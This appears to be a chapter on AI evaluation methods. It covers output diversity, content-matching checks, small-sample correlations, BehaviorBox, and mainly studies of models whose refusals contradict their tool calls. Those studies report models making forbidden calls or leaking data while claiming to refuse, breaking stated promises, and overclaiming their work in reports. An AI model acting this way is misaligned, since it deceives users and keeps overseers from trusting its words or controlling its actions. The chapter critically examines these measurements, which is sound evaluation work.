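A model could also pass the test by repeating its partner's words. Or it could ignore the tenant's latest message and still give a fitting reply about the stain, because it was already discussing the stain a turn earlier. To rule out the second possibility, the evaluator can use Lowe and colleagues' test for listening, replacing the latest message with another tenant's instead of a blank.

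### Less variety in form, more distinct programs

Evaluators also disagree about whether a model produces varied content. A base model has only learned to continue text. Developers then usually train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and often train it further towards answers that people or a scoring program prefer (preference tuning). Many researchers have found that preference tuning makes a model's outputs more alike. Shypula and colleagues suspected that the usual measures counted differences in form, and differences between unusable outputs, as variety.

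They proposed a measure called effective semantic diversity. For K outputs from the same prompt,

D = (number of different meanings among the valid outputs) / K

To apply it without a judge model, they used programs. Each of their 108 tasks described an input, such as a list of up to 30 sets of four numbers, and asked for a function that processes it, but did not say what the function should compute. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and always returned something. Two programs had the same meaning if they gave the same outputs on all the test inputs.

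Shypula and colleagues used the same prompts to compare models from the same family. The models were Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and the Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 models built on them. The researchers also tested creative writing, where they used judge models instead of running programs. The table shows how preference-tuned models differed from models with supervised fine-tuning only. Differences are given as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread. A positive figure means the preference-tuned models scored higher, and anything beyond 0.8 in either direction counts as large.

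| Measure | All programs | Valid programs only | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are valid | +0.97 | – | +2.36 |
| Semantic diversity | +0.77 | −1.31 | +1.54 |
| Variety of syntax | −1.30 | −0.32 | – |
| Variety of wording | −0.83 | −0.05 | +1.48 |
| Embedding distance | −1.86 | −1.39 | −2.39 |

In the first column of figures, preference-tuned models wrote programs that looked more alike by all three older measures but produced more distinct working programs. Someone choosing a model to brainstorm programs would therefore pick a different one depending on the measure. The result comes mainly from models trained with reinforcement learning, where the gain in semantic diversity was very large (d = 2.49, p = 0.004). For direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, the gain was small and not statistically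 significant (d = 0.39, p = 0.27).

In the second column, which covers only working programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more, and the differences in syntax and wording were no longer significant. Their overall gain came from writing more programs that worked. With invented numbers, one model might make 32 attempts and write 10 working programs with 9 distinct meanings, while another makes 32 attempts and writes 24 with 14. The second model is more repetitive, but it gives the user 14 different programs instead of 9.

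Shypula and colleagues used a different formula for that column because D tends to fall as the number of outputs grows. A model that alternates between two meanings scores 2/4 = 0.5 on four outputs and 2/32 ≈ 0.06 on thirty-two. They measured the share of pairs that differ in meaning, which for the same model falls from 0.67 to 0.52 and approaches 0.5 as outputs are added. This measure is reliable only for valid outputs, because their definition counts a working program and a broken one as a differing pair. A model that wrote the same working program 16 times and 16 broken programs would also score 0.52.

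The "adequate quality" requirement is easy to meet here. A function that returns the first number in its input would pass, and one that returns the second would usually count as a new meaning. The measure counts programs that do different things, whether or not they represent distinct, worthwhile ideas.

Preference tuning increased variety of wording in creative writing, so the finding that it narrows form applies only to the code. For writing, Shypula and colleagues also report a large gain in semantic diversity from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning (d = 2.76, p = 0.008). But reinforcement learning scores higher in only four of the nine matched comparisons between the individual models' scores in their appendix. The appendix may use another version of the score, but until someone explains the discrepancy, the code result is the one to rely on.

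### Does variety of meaning survive?

A year later Karouzos and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the loss of diversity "is semantic, not lexical". They studied Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion parameters, because its developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Each copy gave 16 answers to every prompt across 15 tasks. The average embedding distance between answers fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in a version trained to reason before answering and 0.11 in a version trained to answer directly. Variety of wording stayed level or rose. On story prompts, the reasoning version's score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

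The studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. In Shypula and colleagues' results, embedding distance fell for both code and writing, and variety of wording rose for writing, as in Olmo 3. The disagreement is over whether embedding distance measures meaning. For code, this can be checked by running the programs, and that test showed that embedding distance gave the wrong direction of change. Stories can't be checked this way. Sixteen stories might sit close together because they share a plot, or because they share a mood and a polished style. Karouzos and colleagues' contradiction classifier suggests that the trained models' stories still differed logically, so it is too early to say that the plots had converged.

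They also asked how much of the lost variety was worth keeping. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured embedding distance among all outputs and again among correct ones only. If the drop in distance disappears in the second measurement, training has mostly removed mistakes. On IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions about format, 83% of the drop remained among correct outputs. On mathematics problems 57–64% remained, and on two sets of coding problems 38% and less than 10% remained. Losing varied wrong answers does no harm, and *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) likewise treats diversity as meaningful only if it widens the range of valid and useful outputs.

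In fiction, quality is harder to separate from variety. Both fully trained versions of Olmo 3 won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's stories, so they suit someone who wants one story, but they may be bad for a magazine that receives thousands of similar ones.

Measured variety also depends on whether the evaluator compares many answers to one prompt or answers to different prompts. According to *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), earlier work found that training on human preferences reduced variety among answers to the same prompt more than variety across prompts. A model could therefore give nearly the same poem to every user who asks for a birthday poem, while its output as a whole looked varied.

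*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of a model's outputs with that of a target set, and finds that outputs can be too varied as well as too uniform, depending on the model and the data. If a thousand customers ask a bank's chatbot how much a particular fee is, the answers should all mean the same thing.

### When pauses differ and the text appears not to

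An evaluator sometimes wants to show that content did not change. In *Hear You in Silence*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a support chatbot that replied at once to a practical question but waited up to 16 seconds after a painful disclosure. Fifty people discussed a career problem and a relationship problem. Half the participants used this agent, and half used one that always replied as fast as it could. Both agents ran on GPT-4o. In both scenarios, users rated the pausing agent as more human-like and the conversation as smoother. In the career scenario, they also felt better listened to (5.74 against 5.05 out of 7).

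To attribute the result to the pauses, Jiang and colleagues had to rule out a difference in the text. They calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of replies from the pausing agent, then between its replies and the other agent's. If the two agents said different things, the second similarity should be lower.

| Scenario | Similarity within the pausing agent's replies | Similarity between the two agents' replies | p | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
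|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 0.203 | 0.199 | 0.440 | 0.033 |
| Relationship | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.494 | 0.085 |

Neither difference was significant, and the low divergences mean that the two sets of similarity scores overlapped heavily. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the agents' content was similar and that the ratings therefore more likely reflect the pacing.

A p-value of 0.494 means that, if there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about half the time. It doesn't mean that the texts were the same, because a study too small or noisy to detect a real difference can also produce a high p-value. To support sameness, an evaluator has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. If a difference of 0.05 would matter, an estimate of 0.01 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.04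 supports sameness. The same estimate with an interval from −0.10 to 0.12 does not, although neither is significantly different from zero. To judge whether the divergences are large, the evaluator could randomly split a single agent's replies in half several times and see how much the halves usually diverge.

The gaps in the table are tiny, so a larger sample might well confirm that average similarity hardly differed. The greater difficulty is that average similarity can stay the same while the text changes. Jiang and colleagues give the figure for similarity within a group only for the pausing agent. Suppose that the other agent's replies had a similarity of 0.45 with one another. They would then share something that the pausing agent's replies lacked, even if the two figures in the table were identical. The squared distance between the average embeddings of two groups is roughly

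(similarity within A) + (similarity within B) − 2 × (similarity between A and B)

The values 0.25, 0.45 and 0.25 give a result of 0.20, which is far from zero. The calculation requires the figure for the second group.

The agents also had different instructions. Besides timing its replies, the pausing agent chose among eight strategies, some of which changed what it wrote. In 103 of its 426 classified turns, it used a strategy that restates what the user said and invites them to say more. In another eight turns, it used one that guides the user through a breathing exercise. An embedding may place a question about a job interview close to a reply giving interview tips, because both are on the same topic. The pausing agent may therefore have differed from the other agent in its acts, and users may have liked being asked. Labelling the acts in both sets of replies would help to settle this,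 but it would be better to show people identical replies with and without the pauses.

### A correlation of 0.002

The opposite inference, that two measures are unrelated, has the same problem. The Model Temperament Index has two measures of compliance. In the first, the model is given format requirements, such as writing exactly three sentences or using no adjectives, and a script records the share it meets. In the second, the model gives an opinion, for example on whether remote work is more productive than office work. The user then pushes back for five turns, starting with polite disagreement and ending by questioning the model's competence. The score is the share of these conversations in which the model reverses its position.

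Across nine instruction-tuned models, Jeong found a correlation of 0.002 between how well a model followed formatting instructions and whether it gave up its opinions, and called the two "fully independent". Qwen3 had the best format score (0.947) and never gave up an opinion, while Gemma 2 scored 0.901 and gave way every time. If the two really are independent, a buyer can't use a model's obedience to formatting instructions to predict whether it will stand by its answers.

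Nine models are too few to establish that. The standard way to put a confidence interval around a correlation r is to convert it with

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For nine models that is 0.41, so the 95% interval runs about 0.80 either side of zero. Converted back, it covers correlations from roughly −0.66 to 0.66. The data are compatible with no relationship, with a fairly strong tendency for obedient models to give up their opinions, and with an equally strong tendency the other way.

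The result also depends heavily on which models are included. Recalculating from Jeong's published scores without SmolLM2, the smallest model, gives a correlation of 0.32. Leaving out Phi-4-mini instead gives −0.25.

The format scores also varied little. The four models that Jeong tested first all scored between 0.87 and 0.95, and he noted that the task did not distinguish between them. The full set of nine ranged from 0.68 to 0.95, with only two below 0.82, whereas the opinion scores ranged from 0 to 1. When a measure varies little, random error makes up more of its variation, and a real relationship with another measure is harder to detect.

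Jeong acknowledges the narrow range but still thinks independence is the better interpretation, partly because a narrow range can't explain Qwen3, which follows formats well without giving up its opinions. Qwen3 rules out a perfect link between the two, but not a moderate correlation, which allows exceptions.

The opinion score is also flawed as a content measure, because a model that takes no position can score as perfectly firm. A script searches for phrases such as "I believe" and for words of agreement or disagreement, and records a change when the position reverses. A model that answers "it depends" six times has no position to reverse. Three of the nine models scored zero, and someone should read their transcripts before describing them as resistant to pressure.

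### Why BehaviorBox works with words

Most of these measures give one score to a whole reply or a whole model. Tjuatja and Neubig (*BEHAVIORBOX*, 2025) argue that such scores hide differences that appear only at a much finer level of detail. Their example is perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

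Two models can have the same perplexity for different reasons. Suppose a text is half formal prose and half slang. One model might have a perplexity of 4 on the prose and 16 on the slang, and another the reverse. Both would have an overall perplexity of 8, the geometric mean of the two values (√(4 × 16) = 8). Tjuatja and Neubig found that the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 had nearly equal perplexities, 9.86 and 9.80, on about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and academic papers.

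BehaviorBox is a method for finding the kinds of words that one language model predicts better than another. It represents each word by an embedding of the word in its context, together with the probability each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks each representation into a few recurring features, then groups words that are used in similar ways and that one model predicts better. The groups can be specific, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. Larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect, and models trained for chat were better at predicting some features of dialogue.

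In principle, the method works on units of any size, from a token to a document. A token is the fragment, often shorter than a word, that a model produces at each step. Tokens are closest to what the model was trained to predict, but they are harder for people to interpret, and different models split text into tokens differently, so their probabilities can't be compared token by token. Sentences and phrases are easier to sort into meaningful groups, but code and mathematical expressions don't divide neatly into them, and a score for a whole sentence could hide the one word on which two models differ. Tjuatja and Neubig use words, which they describe as a balance between detail and interpretability, and they acknowledge that they also chose words partly for engineering convenience.

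Those reasons make sense for finding differences that nobody thought to look for. They are poor reasons to work at word level when testing a claim about advice or refusals, since no single word contains a refusal. BehaviorBox also measures how well each model predicts text that others wrote, so a model might score well on slang that it never uses with a customer.

Such a fine-grained search makes chance findings more likely. BehaviorBox learns up to 3,000 features and keeps those with a large gap between the models, so some gaps may be flukes. This is a particular concern because Tjuatja and Neubig drew the example words from the same data they had used to find the features. They present the method as a way to generate hypotheses, so an evaluator who finds that one model is better at conditional "were" should collect new sentences containing it and test both models again.

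## Comparing what a model says with what it does

Measuring only a model's text misses what the model does through software. A model can tell a user that it won't open a patient's record and, in the same run, send the command that opens it. An evaluator would record a refusal from the reply alone but a violation from the tool log alone. To find out how often the two disagree, the evaluator needs both the reply and the log from each run.

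### Scoring both channels in one episode

An episode runs from the user's request to the model's final reply and includes every tool call in between. The evaluator labels the text (did the model refuse?) and the calls (was any of them forbidden?) separately, then counts the combinations. Here are invented results for 100 episodes, each starting with a harmful request:

| | Forbidden call | No forbidden call | Total |
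|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in text | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Does not refuse | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The model both refuses and makes a forbidden call in 10% of all episodes. A forbidden call accompanies 20% of its refusals (10 of 50), and a user can judge from this rate how far to trust a refusal. If the operator's monitor treats every refusal as safe, it would miss 25% of the forbidden calls (10 of 40), because those calls come with a refusal.

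None of these rates can be worked out from the totals alone. If a model refuses in a share r of episodes and makes forbidden calls in a share c, the overlap can be anything from max(0, r + c − 1) to min(r, c). If r is 50% and c is 40%, the overlap can be anything from 0% to 40%. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, for scoring refusals and completed harm on the same runs without reporting the overlap. The criticism is fair, but their example is wrong. They say that the overlap could be near zero with a refusal rate of 60% and a harm rate of 80%, when it would have to be at least 40%.

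### Refusals that come with forbidden calls

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in February 2026, three American (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) and three Chinese (DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5). Each model played an assistant in six fields (drug safety, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure), with four or five mock tools in each. The harmful requests ranged from plain demands for restricted data to tricks such as a made-up emergency. A program checked every tool call against written rules and searched the final reply for refusal phrases. The results cover 13,533 episodes with harmful requests and 3,887 with legitimate ones.

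Every episode with a harmful request falls into one of four categories. The last column gives the results for GPT-5.2 when its system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) urged it to use its tools.

| Category | Forbidden call | Final reply | GPT-5.2, urged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | Anything | 16% |
| Gap | Yes | Refuses and reveals no planted personal data | 28% |
| Leak | Yes | Reveals planted personal data | 54% |
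| Other unsafe | Yes | Neither | about 2% |

GPT-5.2 refused without revealing personal data in 266 of these episodes, but made a forbidden call in 211 of those (79.3%). With the same instructions, the rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. When a different system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorised, the rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek, and 219 gap episodes remained across the six models.

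The reverse rate, the share of forbidden calls that came with such a refusal, can be calculated from the published percentages and is lower. It is about a third for GPT-5.2 (28% out of 84%) and about 11% for DeepSeek under the cautious prompt (7% out of 62%). Cartagena and Teixeira use the 79.3% to argue that a monitor relying on refusals would miss most dangerous actions for some models, but this confuses the two rates. A monitor that cleared these refusals and flagged every other reply would miss about a third of GPT-5.2's forbidden calls, which is still a lot.

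### Why a gap rate of zero does not show safety

A model that never refuses can't contradict its own refusals, so its gap rate is zero no matter how many forbidden calls it makes. DeepSeek came close to this when urged to use tools, with a gap rate of 1% and forbidden calls in 50% of episodes.

The gap rate can also rise while a model gets safer. When the cautious prompt replaced a neutral one, DeepSeek's forbidden calls fell from 79% of episodes to 62%, but its gap rate rose from 4% to 7%. The model was probably refusing more often but still making forbidden calls in some of the new refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira therefore use the absence of forbidden calls as their main safety measure, and the gap rate as a measure of how reliable refusals are.

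The main measure has its own weakness, because a model that rarely uses tools will look safe. Under the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of episodes and the other models in 21–33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of episodes. In episodes with at least one call, it avoided forbidden calls 24% of the time, compared with 11–15% for the others. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement.

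That conclusion goes too far, because leaving a tool alone is usually the right response to a harmful request, and dropping those episodes discards most of Claude's successes. A better way to tell caution from reluctance is to give the model legitimate tasks that need the same tools. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) did this for 11 of its harmful requests, and the 30 models tested completed 82.8% of the matching legitimate tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all 110 of its legitimate trials and took no harmful action on the paired requests, so an inability to use the tools can't explain its safe record there.

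### The same request in chat and with tools

A gap can also mean that a model refuses a request in one conversation and carries it out in another. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Behavior Beyond Text* with 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. They wrote each request in three versions: a chat version with no tools, a normal version with tools, and a "stress" version with tools and added pressure. Half the requests were harmful, which gave 384 matched sets for each of five models. The gap is the share of requests refused in chat for which the model made an unsafe call in the matching tool version.

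| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat (calculated) | Gap under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The most striking figure, 66%, is for one model under pressure. In the normal tool version, the gap ranged from 10% to 52%.

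These figures come from posing each request once in chat and once with tools, so they don't show a model contradicting itself within an episode. In the tool version, the model may have agreed to the request in words as well as carrying it out. Gupta and colleagues describe *Mind the GAP* as having the same design, but Cartagena and Teixeira took the refusal and the tool call from the same episode. The two sets of percentages therefore measure different things and can't be compared.

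The tool prompts also named specific tools, while the chat prompts never mentioned any, so the gap could come from having tools, from the different wording, or from both. Some models change their answer when a request is reworded. To find out how much of the gap this explains, an evaluator could reword each chat request, still without tools, and count how often a refusal disappears.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that refusing in text does not predict safe tool use. This is true when comparing models, since Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, yet Qwen's gap was more than twice as large. Within each model, though, a chat refusal does predict something. The fourth column of the table comes from their published rates. For Qwen, unsafe calls made up 54.4% of all the harmful requests in the normal tool version, so among requests it had not refused in chat the rate was

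(0.544 − 0.753 × 0.519) / (1 − 0.753) ≈ 0.62

In all five models, requests refused in chat were less likely to produce an unsafe call, and for Llama the rate was about half as high. Chat refusals therefore do not reliably indicate safe behaviour with tools, but they give some information about which requests are risky.

### Looking first and refusing afterwards

An early tool call may be exploratory. Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the final reply, which a model writes after its calls have returned. A model might query a database, get back private records and decline to pass them on. This explanation fits GPT-5.2's 79.3% especially well, because the system prompt in those episodes included the instruction to "always call the relevant tools first", which would put the call before the decision.

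Cartagena and Teixeira reply that in 167 of the 219 gap episodes under the cautious prompt, the model made exactly one forbidden call and then stopped. This is weak evidence, since a model that was exploring would also look once and then refuse. Their better reply is that the query itself is the violation. Whether that is enough depends on the claim being tested. If a model opens a patient's file without permission and then refuses to discuss it, it has broken a promise not to open such files but kept a promise not to reveal their contents.

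Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) come closer to separating exploration from contradiction in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They gave seven small open-weight models a web address and asked them to use the page for a harmful task. In 33.6% of the calls to fetch the page, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Nawal and colleagues describe these refusals as coming after the call, although the label records only that the turn contained both. Either way, the model had not yet seen the page, so nothing on it could have prompted the refusal.

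The 33.6% shouldn't be compared with GPT-5.2's 79.3%, because the first is a share of calls and the second is a share of refusals. The share of calls also varied by model, from none of Mistral-7B's to 46.6% of Mistral-Nemo's. Fetching a page does little harm in itself, since someone might fetch it to classify or moderate it. The 33.6% therefore shows that words and calls can disagree from the start, but not that the disagreement hurt anyone.

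In a few published transcripts, the mismatch between what the model says and what it does is harder to dismiss. In one from Gupta and colleagues, Gemma 3 refused to retrieve a privileged legal file, said it had only simulated the search, and promised not to run it. The log for the same turn contains the search, with the option for privileged files switched on.

When a model clearly says what it will do before it acts, the statement can be a commitment, and the model can break it. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had models play a repeated game in which both players do well if they cooperate. In one trial, Claude proposed that both players cooperate, then defected while its opponent cooperated. In another, it described mutual defection as cooperation, so it may have confused the options rather than broken a promise. Before counting broken promises, an evaluator needs to check that the model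 identified the options correctly.

### How the count changes with the cases left out

Lumen-bench deals with exploratory calls by screening them out. Bonás and colleagues gave 30 models 108 unethical workplace requests in five languages, such as hiding a hiring filter that excludes women. They set aside episodes whose only calls were database look-ups or had no meaningful arguments. A judge model then read the request, the final text and the calls in the remaining 16,822 episodes and sorted them into four groups:

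- **Comply** (86.19%): the calls carry out the harm and the text doesn't object.
- **Say-do gap** (8.57%): the text refuses or objects, but the calls carry out the harm.
- **Redirect** (4.07%): the model uses the tool defensively, for example to report the request to a compliance officer.
- **Ambiguous** (1.17%): the calls only gather information, or their purpose is unclear.

The model could still have written its objection after acting, but an objection does not restore a deleted file. When Bonás and colleagues replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69.26% of the say-do cases changed something there. The simulation counted some changes too readily, since it recorded a deletion even when no matching file existed.

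The choice of denominator matters far more here than the 1.17% of ambiguous cases. Llama 4 Scout had the highest say-do rate of any model, about twelve times that of Qwen3-14B, but the two contradicted themselves about equally often:

| | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a say-do gap | 137 | about 124 |
| Share of the model's episodes with substantive calls | 50.4% (of 272) | 4.1% (of 3,036) |
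| Share of all the model's episodes | 2.1% (of 6,480) | 1.9% (of 6,480) |

Qwen3-14B looks more consistent only because it usually carried out the harm without objecting. The rate is undefined for three models that made no substantive calls, and reporting it as zero would make them look the same as models that comply without objecting.

The labels add more uncertainty. One Portuguese speaker relabelled 83 cases and agreed with 14 of the judge's 21 say-do labels. The same person also found a say-do gap in 2 of the 24 cases that the judge had labelled "comply". Since that label covers 86% of all cases, those two replies carry a lot of weight:

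0.0857 × 14/21 + 0.8619 × 2/24 ≈ 0.057 + 0.072 = 0.129

The corrected estimate is 12.89%, with a 95% interval from 4.89% to 24.08%, and two replies account for more than half of it. Two other judge models labelled a smaller sample alongside the original judge and also found say-do gaps. The evidence that these gaps exist is therefore stronger than the evidence for how often they occur.

Misreading a model's stated decision can create most of the apparent gap between what it says and what it does. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and compared their stated decisions with their moves. Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to contradict itself 26.4% of the time when a program guessed its decision from phrases in its reasoning, but only 0.7% of the time when it had to write the decision on a labelled line. The program often picked the wrong move when the reasoning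 mentioned two, as in "I could call here, but raising is stronger". It also found no decision in about half of Haiku's replies and left those out.

The labelled line makes consistency easy because the model only has to repeat one word in its move. Wang found more inconsistency one step earlier, between the model's reasoning and its decision. In one hand, Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning, restated a rule to raise above roughly 22%, and then decided to call, which it did. An evaluator would find a contradiction by comparing the move with the rule, but not by comparing it with the stated decision.

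### A manager's reviews and the money it moves

Refusals and forbidden calls are yes-or-no matters, but in many jobs a model both writes a comment and decides how much of something to give, so the evaluator has to compare tone with quantity. Zhang, Febbo and Saini (2026), in *Language–Action Decoupling*, simulated a trading firm with a founder, a manager and two traders, all played by Llama 3.3 70B. Each simulation lasted ten rounds, and the founder put pressure on the manager at one of five levels, from relaxed to threatening. In the version discussed here, the manager wrote each trader a review and, in the same output, divided 2.0 units of capital between them.

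Zhang and colleagues searched the reviews for a fixed list of phrases. Threats to take capital away appeared in 0.3% of the manager's 1,140 messages and in under 1% at every level of pressure. The allocations changed much more. The average difference between the traders' shares rose from 0.55 at the two lowest levels to 0.85 at the three highest, where the founder's instructions tied consequences to performance. The increase was 0.302 (95% interval 0.155 to 0.435).

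The difference did not increase steadily. It peaked at 1.09 at the second-highest level and fell to 0.74 at the highest. Without the peak, the increase shrinks to 0.181 and is no longer significant in one of two tests (p = 0.086). Zhang and colleagues also chose how to group the levels after seeing the results. Even if the effect is real, a manager who gives one trader more money without threatening the other has not said anything false. The fault in the reviews is that they omit something important, which is different from contradicting it.

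To look for contradictions, Zhang and colleagues labelled each review as praise or criticism and checked whether the trader's capital then rose or fell.

| | Capital cut | Capital raised | Share cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 66 | 129 | 34% |
| Criticism | 24 | 5 | 83% |

The manager's reviews tended to agree with its capital decisions, since traders it criticised lost capital far more often than those it praised. It did praise 66 traders whose capital it cut and criticise only 5 whose capital it raised, and Zhang and colleagues at first read this as a sign that it was hiding bad news behind praise. But 87% of these reviews were praise, so many cuts would have come with praise even if tone and money were unrelated. In that case, about 42.7% of the cases would have been contradictory, compared with the actual 31.7%.

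The tone of a review is only loosely related to the direction of the money. If we treat the table as a joint distribution, the direction has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and knowing the tone reduces this by only about 0.08 bits. The amount of money moved was also only weakly correlated with the review's number of words (0.096), praise phrases (0.039) and critical phrases (0.028).

The table covers only 224 of 1,080 reviews. Zhang and colleagues left out 819 in which the phrase list found no clear tone and 37 in which it found a tone but the capital did not move. Including the 37 would lower the contradiction rate to 27% if they counted as agreement, or raise it to 41% if they counted as contradictions. We can't tell how the other 819 would change the rate without a better measure of tone.

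The phrase list is the weakest part of the study, because Zhang and colleagues have not checked it systematically against human readers. They happened to notice three threats of dismissal that it missed. It counts any word beginning with "concern" as criticism and any beginning with "appreciat" as praise, so "I have no concerns" would count as criticism and "I would appreciate an explanation" as praise. In one real review, a manager told a trader that "your contribution to the desk's growth is appreciated" while cutting the trader's capital from 1.50 to 1.20. A human reader might have called that politeness rather than praise. The study supports checking allocations as well as reviews, but it does not show that a careful reader would have learned nothing from the reviews.

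Words predicted acts better when they stated an intention. Before deciding whether to share a market signal, each trader wrote a private note, and phrases such as "not share" helped a program identify signals withheld at the firm's expense. Inspecting the riskiest 5% of decisions would have caught 38% of these cases with the notes and 29% without them, a difference of about three cases out of 34. The notes gave no useful warning a round ahead.

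If models give the same answer in every run, that answer can't predict how they will act in a particular run. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked models how committed they were to following the rules, then put them under pressure to break them. Every model expressed strong commitment in every run, so the reported say-do gaps of 2.9% to 6.2% are the rates at which the models broke the rules. Answers to a harder question, such as what a particular rule requires, might have differed between the runs that ended in violations and those that didn't.

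### When text is still the right measure

If the harm lies in what the reader learns, the evaluator has to read the answer, because a log of tool calls can be badly misleading. In Nawal and colleagues' tests, 67.2% of Mistral-7B's responses were harmful, the third-highest rate of the seven models. Ranking the models by tool calls would have put it first for safety, because it fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, by far the lowest rate, and often gave a harmful answer from memory instead.

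Text is also the right thing to measure when people rely on a model's account of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions and found that a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions on average. This low figure is less worrying given that a typical session had 59 actions, and a report listing them all would be as long as the log. It is more important whether the report leaves out something the user needed to know, such as a deleted file, and whether what it includes is true.

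*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) checks agents' claims about their work against their tool records. An agent that reports reading ten files after opening three has written something false, though it may have done nothing forbidden. The tool records provide evidence only for claims about actions. About a third of the claims in the 5,115 sessions were about outcomes, such as "all tests pass", and an evaluator may have to rerun the tests to check a claim like that.

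## Counting: claims, answers, conversations and tasks

Once an evaluator has checked every claim in a set of answers, they can report the share of claims that are wrong or the share of answers that contain at least one wrong claim. These measures can rank two models in opposite orders, even with the same labels, because an answer with more claims has more chances to include a wrong one. Rankings can also change when an evaluator scores conversations instead of messages, late turns instead of early ones, or the steps a model took in a task instead of the outcome.

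### One wrong claim is enough

Suppose each claim in an answer is wrong with probability p, and that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. A single claim is then right with probability 1 − p, and all n claims in the answer are right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here are two invented models:

| | Claims per answer | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one error | Correct claims per answer |
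|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 4% | 1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 56% | 19.2 |
| Model B | 5 | 8% | 1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34% | 4.6 |

Model A is better for someone looking up one fact, since each of its claims is half as likely to be wrong, while model B is better for someone who will forward the whole answer unread. Neither error rate reflects that model A supplies four times as many correct claims.

In practice errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of a biography wrong and then make no mistakes in the next nine answers. In 100 answers, model A makes 2,000 claims, of which 80 are wrong. If those 80 fall in 80 different answers, 80% of its answers contain an error. If they fill whole answers, only 4% do. The answer-level rate can be anything from p up to np (or 100%, if np is larger), which for model B means 8% to 40%. If each of model A's faulty answers contained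 eight errors, only 10% of its answers would be faulty, and it would probably have a lower error rate than model B on both measures. The evaluator therefore has to count the faulty answers directly, because the error rate per claim doesn't determine the rate per answer.

### Factual errors in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both rates for the same answers. A judge model with web access looked for factual errors in replies to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The first three columns of figures come from OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last column is calculated from them using the formula.

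| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Answers with any error, if errors were independent (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 29% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 70% |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 66% |

Per claim, o3 is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o, but more of its answers contain a major error. The differences are small (0.2 and 1.4 percentage points), and the number of claims may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the claim rate includes minor errors and the answer rate leaves them out. This difference in severity also explains part of why the last column is so much higher than the second. Clustering probably contributes too, but the published rates aren't enough to separate the two effects.

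The size of an improvement also depends on the unit. Compared with o3, GPT-5 Thinking made 65% fewer errors per claim and gave 78% fewer answers with a major error. I divided the rate of answers with a major error by the average number of wrong claims per answer, and got about 20 such answers per 100 wrong claims for o3 and about 14 for GPT-5 Thinking. Either a smaller share of GPT-5 Thinking's errors were major, or its major errors were concentrated in fewer answers.

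People who checked a sample of claims agreed with the judge model 75% of the time. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, the judge had usually caught real errors that the people had missed. Even so, a judge's false alarms matter much more when counting flawed answers than when counting false claims. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of true claims, an answer with 20 true claims and no false ones has a 46% chance of being marked as flawed.

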